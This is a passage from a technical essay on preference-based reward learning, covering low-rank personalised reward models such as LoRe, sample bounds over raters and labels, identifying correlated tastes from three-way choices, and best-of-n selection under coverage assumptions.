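which is invertible and therefore has full rank. When the policy visits all states equally often in the long run, none of its singular values is below 1/(1 + γ), or 0.53 for γ = 0.9, and the largest is 10. It therefore isn't even approximately low-rank.

Leaving out the first few transitions can produce low rank. Skipping k steps multiplies the table by Pᵏ, which suppresses every pattern that fades quickly. A pattern that halves at each step shrinks to 1/32 after five. The slow patterns remain, such as which part of a building the agent is in, and there may be few of those. This is reasonable evidence for low rank in long-run predictions but not in rewards, because a reward belongs to the present step and averaging over the future has not smoothed it.

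### People as rows

The best-developed evidence from similar problems comes from personalised reward models, which are trained to predict what a particular person will like. Here the table has a row for each person and a column for each pairing of a prompt with a language model's response. Low rank means that people's preferences differ in only a few ways, as Candès and Tao assumed for film ratings.

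*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models each user's reward function as a weighted mixture of B shared reward functions, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a user prefers the response with the higher reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the difference between the two rewards. Training fits the shared functions and the users' weights together. For a new user, the shared functions stay fixed and a few comparisons determine the weights.

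Low rank across users isn't enough here because there are far too many columns, one for each text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹²²⁶ texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and each shared reward function has an entry for every one. Bose and colleagues represent each text by 4,096 numbers from a reward model that others had already trained, and make each shared function linear in those numbers. Their method therefore relies on low rank to share information across users and on pretrained features to share it across texts.

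They tested it on users whose comparisons they had not used to train the shared functions. The table compares it with a single reward model for all users, built on the same features.

| Data | Comparisons per new user | Accuracy, one model for all | Accuracy, LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated users, similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, real annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
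| PRISM conversations, real users | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users were mixtures of ten existing reward models, so their table had rank at most ten, and the high accuracy shows mainly that the method works when its assumption is true. The results on real people are more informative. The gain is small on Reddit summaries, with standard deviations of just over one point across repeated runs, and much larger on PRISM, a collection of conversations with participants from 75 countries.

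It is less clear that low rank explains the PRISM result. Bose and colleagues trained on 643 users with 3.84 comparisons each, or about 2,470 in total. Even with B = 2, the smallest value they considered, the model has 9,478 adjustable parameters. The labels can't determine all of these, so much of the model's performance must come from the pretrained features. A new user's answers to four given questions can distinguish at most 16 kinds of person. The paper's comparison methods don't include a control that gives every new user the average weights of the existing users. Only a gain over that control would have to come from personalisation.

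The experiments also don't show the rank of human preferences. Bose and colleagues used held-out data to choose B between 2 and 50, but they don't report the chosen values. The Reddit training data had only 20 users, so a B of 20 or more wouldn't restrict how users relate, because each could have their own reward function.

An accuracy of 71% is also hard to interpret without knowing how consistent people are. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 0.9 in reward. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the better one a 71% chance of being preferred, so even a perfect reward model would be right only 71% of the time. Asking people the same questions twice would help show whether their answers are that noisy. If they are, people should agree with themselves only about 59% of the time. If they agree much more often, the reward model is missing some structure.

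With four comparisons per user, the weights are necessarily uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) objects that existing methods of this type estimate a single set of weights for each user, with no measure of uncertainty and without using patterns shared with other users. It argues that the resulting personalisation is inaccurate and unreliable. The objection matters most when a system then optimises its responses against those weights.

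### More raters or more labels

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proposed the same architecture at about the same time, and analysed how many people the training data should include. Suppose m raters each give n labels. The difference between a model's loss on these data and its loss on the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

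(1/3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂) ) ],

where g = ln(2/δ). V₁ is the average variance of the loss within one person's labels, and V₂ is the variance between people's average losses. The loss lies between 0 and 1.

More labels per person reduce only the term V₁/n. If people's average losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, then even with unlimited labels the bound is 0.15 for 20 raters and 0.013 for 643. When the evidence for an assumption is that it worked for other people, the strength of that evidence depends mostly on the number of people. By this measure, PRISM's 643 users provide far better evidence than the 20 annotators of the Reddit data, though each annotator gave many more labels.

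For a fixed number of labels, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a different rater. But a learner with only one label per person can't discover how people differ. Suppose half of a population likes long, formal answers and the other half likes neither quality. In a second population, half the people like long answers and half like formal ones, but the two tastes are independent. If the learner asks each person about only length or only formality, the answers split evenly in both populations. The learner has to ask some people both questions to tell the populations apart.

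Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features from the raters' comparisons, without being given the 13 properties. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's preferences correctly about 70% of the time. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible outcomes, too few to tell all 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users apart. Accuracy rose with the number of raters in training. With 32 or more learned features, it hardly depended on how much the users disagreed.

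Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, language models from 2024, served as one baseline and predicted no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompt. A second baseline took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, and adjusted its final layer to each new user. It did no better than the unadjusted model. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned this way can't capture how people differ. That may be too strong, since Bose and colleagues also started from a reward model that doesn't distinguish between people and did adapt it to new users. They first used many users' data to find a few directions that mattered, whereas adjusting a whole final layer with ten labels leaves far too many weights free.

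To get closer to real people, Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as simulated users. They held out one at a time and adapted their own model to it with 50 comparisons. Their model matched or significantly beat the simpler methods in most cases. They kept only the examples on which at least three of the simulated users disagreed with the majority, so the result applies to contested questions rather than average ones.

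### What a comparison can reveal

How people express their preferences also determines which structure we can learn from them. Suppose three responses are equally popular on average. Responses 1 and 2 are near copies, so each person likes them about equally, while opinions of response 3 are independent of opinions of the other two. Any two responses split the population evenly. The same would be true if opinions of all three were independent, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from pairwise comparisons, however many we collect, if each comes from a different person.

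Asking people to choose the best of three responses distinguishes the two cases. If opinions of the responses are independent, each response wins a third of the time. If responses 1 and 2 are near copies, response 3 wins half the time and the other two win a quarter each, because they split the support of the same people. About a hundred answers would usually be enough to see the difference.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in general in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. Pairwise comparisons can't identify the correlations, but choices among three items provably can. The paper also provides an efficient estimator with a finite-sample guarantee. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Correlation to Achieve Faster Learning Rates in Low-Rank Preference Bandits* (2022), described correlated tastes by giving each item an average appeal plus a random part, with a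 matrix of correlations between the random parts. It also noted that an ordinary bandit algorithm can't exploit such correlations.

The correlations matter once a system can offer more than one response. If each person's liking for a response has standard deviation 1 around the average, a choice between two independent responses is worth 0.56 more on average than one response alone, while a choice between two near copies adds nothing. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons from anonymous people can't be used to determine which pair to offer.

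Recording who answered also solves the problem. Suppose the same person compares response 1 with 3 and then 2 with 3. If 1 and 2 are near copies, response 3 almost always wins both comparisons or loses both. If the person's opinions of the three responses are independent, this happens only two thirds of the time. Data that identify the rater, such as those of Bose and colleagues and Barreto and colleagues, can therefore reveal correlations that the same comparisons would not show if they were anonymous, provided that each person answers more than once.

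### Language models and pretrained features

For a language model, the states are prompts and the actions are whole responses, so people can label only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Every success in training language models on human preferences therefore depends on some structure. It could be that the reward is a simple function of features the model has already learned, or that the model already produces good answers fairly often, and these assumptions fail in different ways.

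Ji and colleagues assume d known features and a minimum gap Δ between the best response and any worse one. They prove a bound of order d²/Δ² on preference queries, which does not depend on the number of responses. Their algorithm queries a pair of responses only if the difference between the two feature vectors points in a direction it has not yet explored well, and each query reduces the uncertainty in that direction. Standard linear algebra limits the number of queries above an uncertainty threshold Γ to order d/Γ², up to logarithms. The algorithm needs Γ of order Δ/√d to identify the best response, which gives d²/Δ².

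With 4,096 features, as in Bose and colleagues' model, and Δ = 0.1, this comes to 1.7 billion queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The preference dataset in Ji and colleagues' experiments has about 62,000 comparisons, which by the same formula is enough for only about 25 features. If the linear model explains why so few comparisons are enough in practice, only a few dozen of the thousands of directions can matter. That is possible, but it is a further assumption about human preferences that the formula doesn't justify. The minimum gap Δ is also doubtful for free text, because some pair of responses will differ only by a comma.

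An algorithm of this kind can't detect that its features are inadequate. If two responses have the same features, the algorithm computes the difference between them as zero, with no uncertainty, so it never requests a label. Yet a person might strongly prefer one of them, for instance because the other contains a wrong date that the features don't register. In the version for language models, the model supplies its own label when it is confident, so its training data will appear to confirm the mistake.

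Features can also be wrong because the system has to infer them. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider an agent that sees only what a user types, while the reward depends on hidden facts such as the user's goals. The same "fine, thanks" can come from a satisfied user or from one who has given up, and only the earlier conversation distinguishes them. The agent keeps a probability for each hidden state, updates it with a learned model, and computes its reward features from these probabilities. Their bound on the reward error has one part that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and two that don't, which come from errors in the learned model and from a correction for poorly covered features.

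To keep errors in the learned model from building up over a conversation, they assume that

(1 − κ)(4 − 3λ) < 1.

Here κ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and λ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. If observations almost reveal the state, λ is close to zero and κ has to exceed 3/4. The desk robot fails this condition because when it leaves an object alone, it faces the same object at the next step. The next-state distributions from two different objects therefore don't overlap, and κ is zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the robot's features may still be accurate, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

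### When the base model already finds good answers

The other assumption concerns the base model, meaning the language model before training on preferences. If a share q of its answers to a prompt is good, about 1/q samples are enough to find one, just as with randomly chosen cells. More generally, let C be the largest factor by which a good target policy makes any response more likely than the base model does. If the target policy picks at random among the base model's good answers, C is at most 1/q. C measures coverage, and it is large when the base model rarely produces a response that the target policy produces often.

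A simple procedure, best-of-n, draws n responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the predictions on the base model's own responses, with all rewards and predictions between 0 and 1. Best-of-n then falls short of the target policy by at most

(√C + √n) s + e^(−n/C).

The target policy makes no response more than C times as likely as the base model does, so the mean squared error under it is at most Cs² and the mean error is at most √C s. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the same argument bounds its mean error by √n s. The last term comes from accepting each draw from the base model with a probability chosen so that accepted draws follow the target policy. This probability averages 1/C, so the chance that none of the n draws is accepted is at most e^(−n/C). If one is accepted, the response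 that best-of-n returns has at least as high a predicted reward.

With C = 100, n = 500 and s = 0.003, the loss is at most about 0.10. If the reward is exactly linear in 13 features and each label has noise of variance 1, reaching an error of 0.003 takes about 1.4 million labels. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of responses, because of coverage, or on the number of prompts, because they share features. With coverage alone, every unrelated prompt would need about 1/q labels of its own.

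Coverage also doesn't protect a learner that searches too hard with an imperfect reward model. Suppose one response in 100 is good, but one in 10,000 is bad and has a higher predicted reward than any good one. Best-of-n returns a good response only if the sample contains a good one and none of the overrated ones:

| Responses drawn, n | Chance of returning a good one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
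| 460 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 1% |

A test on a few hundred random responses would probably find no overrated ones. Barreto and colleagues tried best-of-n with up to 40 responses for their simulated users, and the personalised model's advantage over the general one grew with n throughout. That is encouraging for modest amounts of search, but it doesn't show what would happen after 10,000 draws, or after reinforcement learning that moves the model far from where it started.

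Coverage has one practical advantage over low rank, which is that one can test it directly on each prompt. If 300 samples include several good answers, the base model covers that prompt, and if they include none, q is probably below 1%. But the test requires someone who can recognise a good answer. On tasks where supervisors can't reliably do that, they can't measure q, and their labels are no more reliable for testing the features.
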